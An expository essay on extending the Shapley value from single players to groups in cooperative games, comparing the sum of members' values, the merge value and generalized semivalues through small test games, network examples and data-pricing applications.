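# Group values in cooperative games: extending the Shapley value to coalitions, and the Grabisch–Roubens interaction index

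## Coalitional games, the Shapley value and four small test games

Cooperative game theory studies what people, firms or political parties can achieve by joining forces, and how much each of them matters to the result. The best-known measure of how much each player matters is the Shapley value, a single number for each player, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. It is now used in economics and politics, and also to rank the nodes of a network and to price the data used in machine-learning models.

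Sometimes we need to assess several players at once. In *The Shapley Group Value*, Flores, Molina and Tejada (2018) give the example of police who can neutralize only a few members of a terrorist network and want to know which ones to choose. The best individuals may not make the best team, so ranking single players isn't enough. Game theorists have proposed several ways to assign a number to a group: add up the members' Shapley values, fuse the group into one player, or remove the members one at a time and total the losses. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens axiomatized an index that instead measures how far the members' contributions depend on one another. All of these methods use the same few definitions.

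### Games and contributions

A coalitional game is a pair $(N, v)$, where $N$ is a finite set of $n$ players and $v$ is a function that gives every subset $S$ of $N$ a number $v(S)$, called its worth, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$. Every subset counts as a coalition, even if no one expects it to form. In *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, Dehez (2015) takes the worth of a coalition to be the least it can gain when the other players take no part. The usual theory also assumes transferable utility, which means that players can pass gains to one another in something like money, so one number per coalition is enough.

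The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain her is $v(S \cup i) - v(S)$, the change in worth when she joins (we follow the custom of omitting braces around single players). In most games, it varies a great deal with $S$. A dummy player, however, adds exactly her own worth $v(i)$ to every coalition she joins. A null player is a dummy whose own worth is zero, so she adds nothing to any coalition.

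The simplest games with any cooperation in them are the unanimity games. Pick a non-empty coalition $T$ and let

$$u_T(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ contains all of } T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a safe opens only when all members of $T$ use their keys, each member has a veto and everyone outside $T$ is a null player.

### Dividends

Every coalitional game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. The weights are the dividends, an idea that John Harsanyi introduced in 1959. The dividend $m(T)$ is the part of $T$'s worth that none of its smaller subsets already produces, and the definition works upwards from single players:

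$$m(i) = v(i), \qquad m(T) = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} m(R).$$

For a pair this gives $m(ij) = v(ij) - v(i) - v(j)$, the surplus from working together. For three players, start from $v(123)$ and subtract the three pair dividends and the three single ones. Each single worth sits inside two of the pair dividends with a minus sign, so subtracting those pairs puts it back twice, and subtracting the single dividends takes it away once. What remains is

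$$m(123) = v(123) - v(12) - v(13) - v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3).$$

The same cancellation works at every size and produces an alternating sum, with $r$ and $t$ for the sizes of $R$ and $T$:

$$m(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{t-r}\, v(R).$$

In combinatorics this is called the Möbius transform of $v$, and *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal) uses the same name.

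The decomposition itself takes one line. Move the sum in the recursion to the other side and it reads $v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$. Since $u_T(S)$ is 1 exactly when $T$ lies inside $S$, this is the same statement as

$$v = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq N} m(T)\, u_T.$$

A game has $2^n - 1$ worths and $2^n - 1$ dividends, and each list determines the other.

Dividends also simplify the formula for marginal contributions. When $i$ joins $S$, she can form new coalitions with any members of $S$ or by herself, so her contribution is the sum of $m(R \cup i)$ over all $R \subseteq S$. Dehez notes that a player is therefore null exactly when every coalition containing her has dividend zero. For a dummy player, only her own dividend, $m(i) = v(i)$, can be nonzero. A coalition's dividend is negative when the coalition is worth less than the sum of the dividends of its smaller subcoalitions.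 A game with no negative dividends is called a positive game.

### The Shapley value in three forms

In *A value for n-person games*, Shapley argued that game theory assumes players can evaluate any prospect, and that "the prospect of having to play a game" should be included. His value has three standard formulas, which always give the same number but suggest different ways of extending it to groups.

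The first is a story about arrivals. The players enter a room one by one, in random order, with all $n!$ orders equally likely. Each receives her marginal contribution to the players already in the room, and her Shapley value is the average:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(P_i \cup i) - v(P_i) \big],$$

where $P_i$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$.

Many orders put the same set in front of $i$. If that set is $T$, its members can arrive in $t!$ ways and the players after $i$ in $(n-t-1)!$ ways. Collecting those orders gives a weighted sum over coalitions:

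$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(T \cup i) - v(T) \big].$$

With three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the two others alone, and 1/3 for joining both. All coalition sizes are equally likely, as are all coalitions of the same size.

The third formula uses dividends. In the game $u_T$ a member of $T$ makes a difference only if she is the last of them to arrive, and the chance of that is $1/t$. Both formulas above are linear in $v$, so the decomposition carries this over to every game:

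$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{t}.$$

The Shapley value splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members and gives each player the sum of her shares. This form is the quickest to compute by hand, and most of the group values also have short expressions in terms of dividends.

### The axioms, and values that drop one of them

The formulas can look like one choice among many. The case for them rests on four axioms:

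- **Efficiency:** the values of all players add up to $v(N)$.
- **Symmetry:** renaming the players renames their values and changes nothing else.
- **Linearity:** the value of a player in $v + w$ is the sum of her values in $v$ and in $w$, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies her value by it.
- **Null player:** a null player gets zero.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. The proof starts with a game $c \cdot u_T$. The players outside $T$ are null, so they get zero. The players in $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts, and efficiency makes each amount $c/t$. Every game is a sum of such games, so linearity determines the value for every game, and the result is the dividend formula. (Shapley used three axioms, because one of his covered both efficiency and null players.) Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, works through this argument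 in detail and examines how much each axiom restricts the possible values.

Efficiency is the axiom most open to dispute. It is natural if the aim is to divide $v(N)$ fairly, and Dehez thinks it turns the Shapley value into more of a normative tool than an answer to Shapley's original question about what a player can expect. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, took up that question and worked out what is left without the axiom. They kept linearity and symmetry, and asked in addition that no player get a negative value in a monotone game (one where adding players never lowers the worth) and that in an additive game, where everyone is a dummy, each player get her own worth. The rules that pass are the semivalues. They are averages of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on coalition size:

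$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus i} p_t \big[ v(T \cup i) - v(T) \big], \qquad p_t \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{t} p_t = 1.$$

Dubey and colleagues also proved that the weights for different numbers of players must fit together in a particular way. Draw a probability $x$ from some fixed distribution $\xi$ on the interval from 0 to 1, let each of the other players turn up independently with probability $x$, and record what $i$ adds to those who came. Every semivalue is the average of that quantity for exactly one $\xi$, with weights

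$$p_t = \int_0^1 x^t (1-x)^{n-t-1}\, d\xi(x).$$

Drawing $x$ uniformly gives the Shapley value, the only efficient semivalue. Fixing $x$ at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, in which all $2^{n-1}$ coalitions of the other players are equally likely. For voting games, Dubey and Shapley explain in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) that the Banzhaf index depends on how many ways a voter can swing the outcome, while the Shapley version depends on how many orders of support make that voter pivotal.

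Some later papers define semivalues separately for each set of players, so the weights need not be consistent across sets. Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, note that this looser definition would allow using the Shapley value when $n$ is odd and the Banzhaf value when $n$ is even. They exclude such hybrids with the Null Player Out axiom, which requires that removing a null player leave every other player's value unchanged.

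### Four test games

Four games are enough to separate most of the proposals for groups.

Game A consists of two separate pairs, $v = u_{12} + u_{34}$. Players 1 and 2 together make one unit of a good, players 3 and 4 together make another, and no other cooperation produces anything. Kępczyński and Skibski use this game as their opening example. The only dividends are $m(12) = m(34) = 1$, and each player receives half of their pair's dividend.

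Game B is the three-player unanimity game, $v = u_{123}$. Only the full player set has any worth, so there is a single dividend of 1 and each player's Shapley value is 1/3. Flores and colleagues call a game of this kind a pure bargaining game.

Game C is three-player majority, in which any coalition of two or more players wins and is worth 1. Each pair has dividend 1. The triple is also worth 1, but the dividends of its pairs already sum to 3, so $m(123) = 1 - 3 = -2$. Each player belongs to two pairs and the triple, and so has Shapley value $1/2 + 1/2 - 2/3 = 1/3$. Averaging over arrival orders gives the same value, since the second player to arrive always completes the majority and each player is equally likely to be second. The game is also unstable. However the players split the one unit, some pair receives less than the 1 it could secure by itself, because giving every pair at least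 1 would take a total of 3/2.

Game D has two substitutes, $v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 1$, as when either of two lamps lights a room and the second adds nothing. Each player alone has dividend 1, the pair has dividend $m(12) = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, and each player's Shapley value is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. Some of the literature excludes such games. Dehez, for instance, assumes superadditivity, meaning that two disjoint coalitions never lose by joining, whereas the players in game D are worth a total of 2 apart but only 1 together. The formulas for dividends and the Shapley value hold without that assumption.

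| Game | Definition | Non-zero dividends | $v(N)$ | Shapley value of each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, two pairs | $u_{12} + u_{34}$ | $m(12) = m(34) = 1$ | 2 | 1/2 |
| B, unanimity | $u_{123}$ | $m(123) = 1$ | 1 | 1/3 |
| C, majority | 1 for any two or more of three players | $m(12) = m(13) = m(23) = 1$, $m(123) = -2$ | 1 | 1/3 |
| D, substitutes | $v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 1$ | $m(1) = m(2) = 1$, $m(12) = -1$ | 1 | 1/2 |

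A coalition needs all three players to earn 1 in game B but only two in game C, yet the Shapley value gives each player 1/3 in both. The Banzhaf value differs between them. In B a player matters only when both others are present, which is one case in four, so each gets 1/4 and the total is 3/4. In C a player matters when exactly one other is present, which is two cases in four, so each gets 1/2 and the total is 3/2. Neither total equals $v(N) = 1$, so the Banzhaf value is not efficient.

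### What number should a group get?

From here on, a group is the set $S$ of players being assessed, and a group value is a rule that assigns a number to every group in every game. It is reasonable to want a group of one to get that player's Shapley value, but this condition doesn't determine the values of larger groups. Game A shows why those are hard to choose. Its four players are interchangeable as individuals, but its pairs are not. If players 1 and 2 leave, one unit of the good is lost, while if players 1 and 3 leave, both units are lost.

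Flores and colleagues use a marketing problem to explain why one might want a group value other than $v(S)$, which is already defined for every group $S$. A firm gives a new product to a set $S$ of people in a social network, others adopt it once enough of their contacts have, and $v(S)$ is the expected final number of adopters. Choosing $S$ to maximize $v(S)$ means planning only for a pessimistic scenario in which nobody outside $S$ adopts the product unprompted.

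The same objection applies to single players. Setting $x = 0$ in the semivalue formula means that no other player is ever present, so the value of player $i$ is just $v(i)$. Using $v(S)$ as the value of a group likewise assumes that no outsider is ever present. It sums the dividends of coalitions inside $S$ and omits every dividend that members of $S$ earn with outsiders. So in game A the group $\{1,3\}$ gets zero, although neither unit can exist without a member of that group, and in game B every pair gets zero despite holding a veto.

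The assumption is not always pessimistic, though. In game D it favors player 1, because $v(1) = 1$ even though player 1 adds nothing once player 2 is there.

The other extreme is to suppose that all the outsiders are already present, which makes the group's number $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$. Then $\{1,3\}$ in game A rises from 0 to 2, $\{1,2\}$ stays at 1, and player 1 in game D falls from 1 to 0. Anyone who proposes a group value has to decide how to weight the cases in between and what to do when two members of the group have a claim on the same dividend.

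## Adding up the members' Shapley values

The simplest group value is the total of the members' Shapley values, which we will call the sum value. Its dividend form follows from the one for single players. Player $i$ gets $m(T)/t$ from each coalition $T$ she belongs to, so in the total that share appears once for every member of $S$ who is also in $T$:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(v) = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{t} = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq N} \frac{|T \cap S|}{t}\, m(T).$$

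The sum of the Shapley values of the members of $S$ includes the whole dividend of a coalition $T$ if $T$ lies inside $S$, none of it if $T$ and $S$ have no member in common, and otherwise a fraction equal to the share of $T$'s members who are in $S$. If two members of $S$ both belong to $T$, the sum includes both of their shares of the dividend.

The values of separate groups add up, so however we divide the players into groups, the groups' values total $v(N)$. We also need only $n$ numbers to compute the value of every group. Kucharczuk and Skibski (2026), who study how to score groups of nodes in a network in *Group Vitality Indices*, treat this as a defect because the sum adds no information beyond the nodes' individual scores. If we use the sum to pick a group of $k$ players, we always get the $k$ players with the highest Shapley values.

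### What the sum leaves out

In game A, players 1 and 2 together make one unit, and players 3 and 4 together make another. The members' Shapley values add up to 1 for both $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. The group $\{1,2\}$ gets all of the dividend $m(12)$, while $\{1,3\}$ gets half of $m(12)$ and half of $m(34)$, with the other halves going to players 2 and 4.

The sum reflects cooperation, since everything a player gets in game A is a share of joint output, but it doesn't show whom she shares that output with. If each of the four players instead made half a unit alone and nobody gained by cooperating, every Shapley value would still be 1/2, so every group would have the same sum value as before. Such different games can have the same Shapley values because a four-player game has 15 dividends, which four Shapley values can't determine.

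The same thing happens with the simplest score for a node in a network, its degree, which is the number of links it has. Kucharczuk and Skibski note that adding up the degrees of a group counts each link to an outsider once and each link between two members twice. A tight cluster can therefore score as high as a group spread across the network, even though fewer links touch the cluster. This total is twice the group's sum value in the game where a coalition is worth the number of links among its members. In that game, each link is a dividend of 1 for the pair it joins, so a node's Shapley value is half its degree.

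### The double-star network

Besides producing ties, the sum can put the wrong group first. In *Evaluating groups with the generalized Shapley value* (2018), Flores, Molina and Tejada give an example with nine nodes. Nodes 4 and 6 are centers with three leaves each (1, 2 and 3 around node 4, and 7, 8 and 9 around node 6), and node 5 is a hub that links the two centers. A coalition is worth 1 if it has at least two nodes and they form a connected piece of the network, and 0 otherwise.

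Each center has a Shapley value of 139/360, the hub has 130/360 and each leaf has −8/360, and the values of all the nodes add up to 1. The leaves have negative values because a leaf is more likely to lower a coalition's worth than to raise it. A leaf raises the worth only if it arrives when its own center is the only node present, which has probability 5/360. It lowers the worth if it arrives when the nodes present form a connected set without its center, because the new coalition is then in two pieces. This has probability 13/360.

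The two centers have the highest individual Shapley values, so the sum ranks them first among pairs, with 278/360, ahead of a center and the hub, with 269/360. But the centers aren't linked to each other, so $v(\{4,6\}) = 0$, while $v(\{4,5\}) = 1$. Flores and colleagues value each pair as a unit by fusing it into a single player, which reverses the order. The fused centers add value only when the hub has already arrived, which happens in half of all arrival orders, so they get 1/2. The pair $\{4,5\}$ gets $1/2 + 47/280$, or about 0.67, as does its mirror image $\{5,6\}$, and every other pair gets less.

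This also happens in games where extra nodes do no damage. Flores and colleagues discuss a network of 15 people, which Narayanam and Narahari devised in 2011 to study how a product spreads. Persons 5 and 4 have the highest Shapley values, but they belong to the same cluster, and giving both of them the product leads to 7 expected adopters. Replacing person 4 with person 11, who ranks fifth, raises that to 8.

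### The argument against the sum

The case against the sum starts from the arrival story. In most of the orders that a Shapley value averages over, the members of a group arrive separately. If players $i$ and $j$ happen to come one right after the other, behind a set $P$, their contributions add up to exactly what the pair contributes:

$$\big[v(P \cup i) - v(P)\big] + \big[v(P \cup ij) - v(P \cup i)\big] = v(P \cup ij) - v(P).$$

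This no longer holds if outsiders arrive in between. A group of $s$ players arrives consecutively in a fraction $s!\,(n-s+1)!/n!$ of the orders, which is only 2/9 for two nodes out of nine.

In the double star, the first five nodes might arrive in the order 1, 4, 7, 5, 6. Center 4 joins leaf 1 and earns 1. Leaf 7 then arrives with no link to either of them and loses 1. Hub 5 earns 0 because leaf 7 is still cut off, and center 6 earns 1 by connecting leaf 7 to the rest. The two centers together earn 2, although no coalition is worth more than 1, and leaf 7's contribution of −1 offsets the excess.

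The next premise is that a group acting as a unit never faces such a sequence. Its members come together or not at all, so only the orders with an unbroken run apply to it. The average over those orders is the value of the group as a single player. For the two pairs in the double star, separating the orders gives:

| Pair | Worth alone | Average when the two arrive together | Average when others come between them | Average over all orders (the sum value) |
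|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{4,6\}$, both centers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| $\{4,5\}$, center and hub | 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The centers rank first only because of the orders in which other players join between them. If the centers always act together, those orders are irrelevant, and the sum of their Shapley values measures their worth as two independent players.

I think the argument is valid, but how widely it applies depends on the second premise. In *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto more or less assume that premise, saying that once players have formed a partnership, the coalition's power is much more relevant than each member's. Flores and colleagues give it more support. The members needn't have agreed on anything or even know each other, as long as an outsider coordinates them. For example, a firm that gives free samples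 to certain people chooses the group, and those people may never find out about each other.

Sometimes the premise holds by construction. Researchers often explain a model's prediction by treating its input variables as players. A variable such as color usually enters the model as several yes-or-no indicators (red or not, blue or not), and many people add up the indicators' Shapley values to get the value for color. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) rejects this practice as unjustified in general, because the encoding changes the number of players. The sum then includes scenarios where we know that a car isn't red but not whether it is blue, even though looking up the car's color would tell us both.

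### Where the sum is the right number

Now suppose that the two centers do act separately. Each joins when it likes and collects its own pay, and afterwards they put the money into one account. If the Shapley value sets the pay, the account holds 278/360. Fusing the centers into one player would give the wrong balance, since nothing about the game changed when they opened the account. Kępczyński and Skibski describe the same reading for a game in which every player is necessary: if the value is a reward, each player should get an equal share and each group the total of its members' shares. (This condition also serves as an axiom that singles out the sum, as a later section explains.)

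Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, make a stronger case, using the example of paying owners for data that train machine-learning models. Owners usually supply whole datasets, and earlier methods treated each dataset as one player. The paper shows that an owner can exploit this by splitting a dataset among shell companies. The pieces together earn more on average than the whole did, provided that the gains from extra data shrink by less and less as the dataset grows (the third difference of expected performance must be positive). The other owners can lose money even though their data haven't changed.

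Their remedy is a requirement they call faithfulness: a group's value must not depend on how the outsiders are grouped. Together with group versions of the usual Shapley axioms, this leaves only the sum. The proof is short. If everyone is in a group of one, the usual axioms give each player her Shapley value. Now put the members of $S$ into one group and leave everyone else alone. By faithfulness, the outsiders' values stay where they were. By efficiency, the groups' values must still add up to $v(N)$, so $S$ gets

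$$v(N) - \sum_{j \notin S} \phi_j(v) = \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(v).$$

The theorem relies heavily on efficiency, which is the right assumption when there is a fixed amount to pay out. But Flores and colleagues leave efficiency out of their axioms, because dividing a fixed amount isn't the main purpose of valuing a group. The police in their example want to know which suspects to arrest, and have no reason to want the values of all the groups in a partition to add up to a particular total. So the theorem is a good reason to pay data owners by the sum, but I don't think it helps much with selecting a group.

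Regrouping changes nothing when the players are single data points, as they are for Lee and colleagues. But even for payments, this protection can fail when the players are accounts or names, because someone can create more of them. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives a simple example with two providers, A and B. When the task needs both, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A poses as two providers and the task needs all three names, each name gets 1/3 and A collects 2/3. The paper also proves that no payment rule can match the Shapley value exactly for the reported names and still resist this trick in every monotone game.

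In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) compare two ways of explaining a prediction by groups of variables: adding up the variables' Shapley values, or treating the groups as the players. They prove that the results agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Every coalition that crosses a group boundary then has a dividend of zero. The weight $|T \cap S|/t$ is therefore 1 or 0 for every coalition $T$ with a nonzero dividend, and the sum value of a group $S$ is $v(S)$.

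When those conditions fail, Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum. They also raise a practical objection, that computing the sum requires computing every individual value first. With 50 variables in five groups, treating the groups as the players cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. Lee and colleagues have since weakened this objection with a method that estimates the sum without computing the individual values.

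### Three questions about one group

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate three questions: what the members receive, what the group is worth as a unit, and how much its members depend on one another. Kępczyński and Skibski make part of this distinction by separating a group's total worth from its synergy. If nobody gains from cooperation, a group's total worth is the sum of what its members make alone, and the synergy of any group of two or more is zero. But the amount the members receive can also differ from their worth as a unit.

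In Game C, three-player majority, the three questions have different answers. The members of the pair $\{1,2\}$ receive $1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3$ in total. As a unit, they have a majority and add 1 whether or not player 3 is present, so the pair is worth 1 however those two cases are averaged. How much players 1 and 2 depend on each other varies with player 3. If player 3 is absent, neither can win without the other, but if player 3 is present, either of them is enough and the second adds nothing.

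## Treating the group as a single player

If the members of a group always act together, we can replace them with one player and work out that player's Shapley value. Remove the members of $S$ from the game and add a new player, written $[S]$, which leaves $n-s+1$ players. Then give each coalition in the new game its old worth, reading $[S]$ as shorthand for all the members of $S$:

$$v_{[S]}(T) = v(T), \qquad v_{[S]}(T \cup [S]) = v(T \cup S), \qquad T \subseteq N \setminus S.$$

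Treating the group as a single player gives the merged game. In game C, three-player majority, merging the pair $\{1,2\}$ leaves two players, $[12]$ and 3. The merged player is worth 1 alone, player 3 is worth 0 alone, and together they are worth 1. Player 3 is therefore null, and the merged player's Shapley value is 1.

We call the Shapley value of $[S]$ in the merged game the merge value of $S$, written $M_S(v)$. Marichal and colleagues call it the Shapley generalized value, and Flores and colleagues call it the Shapley group value. If $S$ has only one player, merging changes nothing, so the merge value is that player's ordinary Shapley value.

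Merging gives the members no new abilities. Every worth in the merged game is the worth of some coalition in the original game, and two nodes of a network that had no link before the merger still have none afterwards. But fewer coalitions can form. Merging a pair rules out the half of all coalitions that contain exactly one member of the pair. Merging 10 of 20 players leaves only 2,048 of the 1,048,576 subsets.

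### Two formulas for the merge value

Putting the merged game into the Shapley formula gives

$$M_S(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{t!\,(n-s-t)!}{(n-s+1)!}\,\big[v(T \cup S) - v(T)\big].$$

In the arrival story, the fused player and the $n-s$ outsiders enter the room in random order, so the group is equally likely to find any number of outsiders from 0 to $n-s$ already there.

In game A, which has two separate pairs, the outsiders to the group $\{1,3\}$ are 2 and 4. The group adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to $\{2\}$, 1 to $\{4\}$ and 2 to $\{2,4\}$. These contributions have weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 respectively, so the merge value is 1. The group $\{1,2\}$ adds 1 to any coalition of outsiders, so its merge value is also 1.

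To get the formula in terms of dividends, start with a unanimity game $u_T$. If $T$ and $S$ have no member in common, the fused player is null. If they overlap, a coalition earns the unit only when it contains $[S]$ and every outsider in $T$. The merged game is then a unanimity game in which $|T \setminus S| + 1$ players are necessary, and each of them has Shapley value $1/(|T \setminus S|+1)$. By linearity,

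$$M_S(v) = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \varnothing} \frac{m(T)}{|T \setminus S| + 1}.$$

The group takes one share of the dividend of $T$, the same as each outsider in $T$, no matter how many members of $S$ belong to $T$. In the sum value, each of those members takes a share. The two rules differ only when $T$ contains at least two members of $S$ and at least one outsider. If $T$ lies inside $S$, the group gets the whole dividend under both rules, and if $T$ contains just one member of $S$, the group gets one share under both.

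Game A has no such coalitions, because all its dividends belong to pairs. Merging therefore doesn't break the tie between $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. Kępczyński and Skibski note that in the network game where each link is worth 1, the merge value of a group of nodes is likewise the sum of their Shapley values.

For the pair $\{1,2\}$ in the other test games:

- In game B, the three-player unanimity game, the pair shares the only dividend with player 3 and gets 1/2, whereas the sum value is 2/3.
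- In game C, it gets $1 + 1/2 + 1/2 - 2/2 = 1$.
- In game D, with two substitutes, there are no outsiders, so the pair gets $v(12) = 1$.

The merge value also measures how much worth is lost, on average, when the group leaves. Suppose that everyone starts in the room and people leave in random order, with the group leaving together. Each order of leaving is an order of arrival reversed, so the average loss when the group leaves equals its average contribution when it arrives. In *A game theoretic approach to group centrality*, Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014) conclude that one number can measure both a group's power to achieve a goal and its power to prevent others from achieving it.

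### Joining a random coalition of outsiders

The merge value belongs to a larger family that Marichal and colleagues call generalized semivalues. Each one gives a group $S$ its expected contribution $v(T \cup S) - v(T)$ when it joins a randomly chosen coalition $T$ of outsiders. The probability of choosing $T$ may depend on the sizes of $S$, $T$ and $N$, but not on who the players are. The idea came from mathematical work on how strongly a set of variables can influence a yes-or-no function, which came from the search for voting schemes that are hard to manipulate.

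As with the semivalues for single players, we can draw a probability $x$ and let each outsider turn up independently with that probability. The group's contribution includes the dividend $m(T)$ only if all the outsiders in $T$ turn up. If $T$ contains $k$ outsiders, this happens with probability $x^k$, so the weight of $m(T)$ is the average of $x^k$. The distribution of $x$ can vary with group size, and Marichal and colleagues proved that each generalized semivalue has exactly one distribution for each size.

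| Member of the family | Distribution of $x$ | Weight of $m(T)$ with $k$ outsiders | $\{1,2\}$ in A | $\{1,3\}$ in A | $\{1,2\}$ in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (the merge value) | uniform on 0 to 1 | $1/(k+1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf | always 1/2 | $1/2^k$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Chaining | density $s x^{s-1}$ | $s/(s+k)$ | 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Internal, $v(S)$ | always 0 | 1 if $k = 0$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
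| External, $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$ | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf members coincide here only because the test games are small. For a dividend that involves two outsiders, the Shapley weight is 1/3 and the Banzhaf weight is 1/4. Under the chaining value, which is named after a related interaction index, larger groups join when more of the outsiders are already present, on average. The average $x$ is 1/2 for a single player, 2/3 for a pair and 9/10 for a group of nine.

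In games C and D, all five members give the pair $\{1,2\}$ a value of 1, because the pair adds 1 to every coalition of outsiders.

### The dummy coalition axiom

A group like that, which adds exactly $v(S)$ to every coalition of outsiders, is called a dummy coalition. Its members needn't be dummy players. In game C, the pair $\{1,2\}$ is a dummy coalition, but player 1 adds nothing to the empty coalition and 1 to $\{2\}$. Marichal and colleagues require a dummy coalition's value to be its worth, $v(S)$. Together with additivity, symmetry and positivity (no group gets a negative value in a monotone game), this axiom characterizes the generalized semivalues. Their axioms also include a technical one for groups that contain people who aren't in the game.

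Most of the formula follows from the dummy coalition axiom. If $S$ is a dummy coalition in some game, we can change the worth of one coalition that contains some members of $S$ but not all of them. The definition of a dummy coalition doesn't involve that worth, so $S$ is still a dummy coalition and must still get $v(S)$. In a linear formula, this is possible only if the changed worth has weight zero. The same argument works for every coalition that splits the group, so only the worths $v(T \cup S)$ and $v(T)$ can affect the group's value. The axiom also implies that they enter as contributions $v(T \cup S) - v(T)$ with weights that add up to 1. Positivity then rules out negative weights, and symmetry makes the weights depend only on sizes.

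The sum value fails the axiom, because it gives the dummy coalition $\{1,2\}$ in game C only 2/3.

### Partnerships

To pick out the Shapley member of the family, Marichal and colleagues use the idea of a partnership. A group $P$ is a partnership if its members add nothing to any coalition of outsiders unless all of them are present:

$$v(R \cup T) = v(T) \quad \text{for every } R \subsetneq P \text{ and every } T \subseteq N \setminus P.$$

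In game A, the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ are partnerships but $\{1,3\}$ isn't. In game B every pair is a partnership, and in game C no pair is. A partnership behaves like a single player, so we lose no information about the game by merging its members.

Marichal and colleagues then offer three axioms, any one of which is enough:

- **Reduced partnership consistency:** a partnership has the same value as the single player who replaces it in the merged game.
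- **Second dummy coalition axiom:** if a dummy coalition $T$ joins a group $S$, the new value is the value of $S$ in the game without $T$, plus the value of $T$.
- **Recursivity:** for any two groups $S$ and $T$ with no common members, the value of $S \cup T$ is the value of $S$ when $T$ is absent, plus the value of $T$ when $S$ is always present.

For generalized semivalues, they proved that these axioms are equivalent. Each means that a group of $s$ among $n$ players has the same weights as a single player among $n-s+1$, so we must value every group by merging it into a single player. The consistency axiom is enough to imply this even though it applies only to partnerships, because $S$ is a partnership in $u_T$ whenever $T$ contains $S$, and those games determine the weight for every number of outsiders.

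The last step is to choose a value for single players. If their values must add up to $v(N)$, the result is the merge value. This efficiency condition applies only to single players, not to larger groups. If instead the values of any two players must add up to the value they would get as one merged player, the result is the Banzhaf member.

The chaining value instead assumes that a partnership's value is a multiple of one member's value, and that the multiple depends only on the number of members, $p$. In the game $u_P$, the partnership gets 1 and each member gets its Shapley value, $1/p$, so the multiple is $p$. A partnership therefore gets the sum of its members' Shapley values, which is why the chaining value of $\{1,2\}$ in game B is 2/3. The two approaches differ in whether they count people who can do nothing without each other as one player or as $p$ players.

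### A characterization without efficiency

Flores and colleagues derive the merge value from four axioms, none of which is efficiency. One requires that adding a null player to a group leave the group's value unchanged. Another requires the value to be linear in the game. A third requires a group of size $s$ to get $1/(n-s+1)$ in the game $u_N$, where nobody can produce anything unless all $n$ players cooperate.

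The remaining axiom, coalitional balanced contributions, extends an idea that Roger Myerson introduced for single players. Let $i$ and $j$ be two players outside $S$. The effect of $j$ on what $i$ adds to the group is the rise in the group's value when $i$ joins it, minus the same rise in the game without $j$. The axiom requires this to equal the effect of $i$ on what $j$ adds.

The proof removes null players one at a time. By linearity, we only need to consider the games $u_T$, in which every player outside $T$ is null. If such a player belongs to the group, we can drop her from it by the null player axiom. If she is outside the group, coalitional balanced contributions and an induction on the number of players show that we can drop her from the game. This leaves only the members of $T$, all of them necessary, and the axiom for $u_N$ gives the group $1/(|T \setminus S| + 1)$, which is the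 dividend weight of the merge value.

If we replace $1/(n-s+1)$ by $s/n$ and keep the other three axioms, we get the sum value. So anyone who accepts those three axioms can choose between the two group values by deciding what a group should get when every player is needed. Flores and colleagues defend $1/(n-s+1)$ with the example of a vote that must be unanimous. A party with one seat can block the bill just as a party with many seats can, so they regard the two as equally powerful. This argument is convincing if the value measures power, but $s/n$ seems at least as natural if it measures pay.

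Flores and colleagues also remark that their null player axiom is equivalent to the dummy coalition axiom. This cannot hold in general, because the sum value satisfies the null player axiom but fails the dummy coalition axiom in game C. The chaining value satisfies the dummy coalition axiom but fails the null player axiom. In the game $u_{12}$ with an added player 3 who contributes nothing, the chaining value of player 1 is 1/2, but that of the group $\{1,3\}$ is 2/3.

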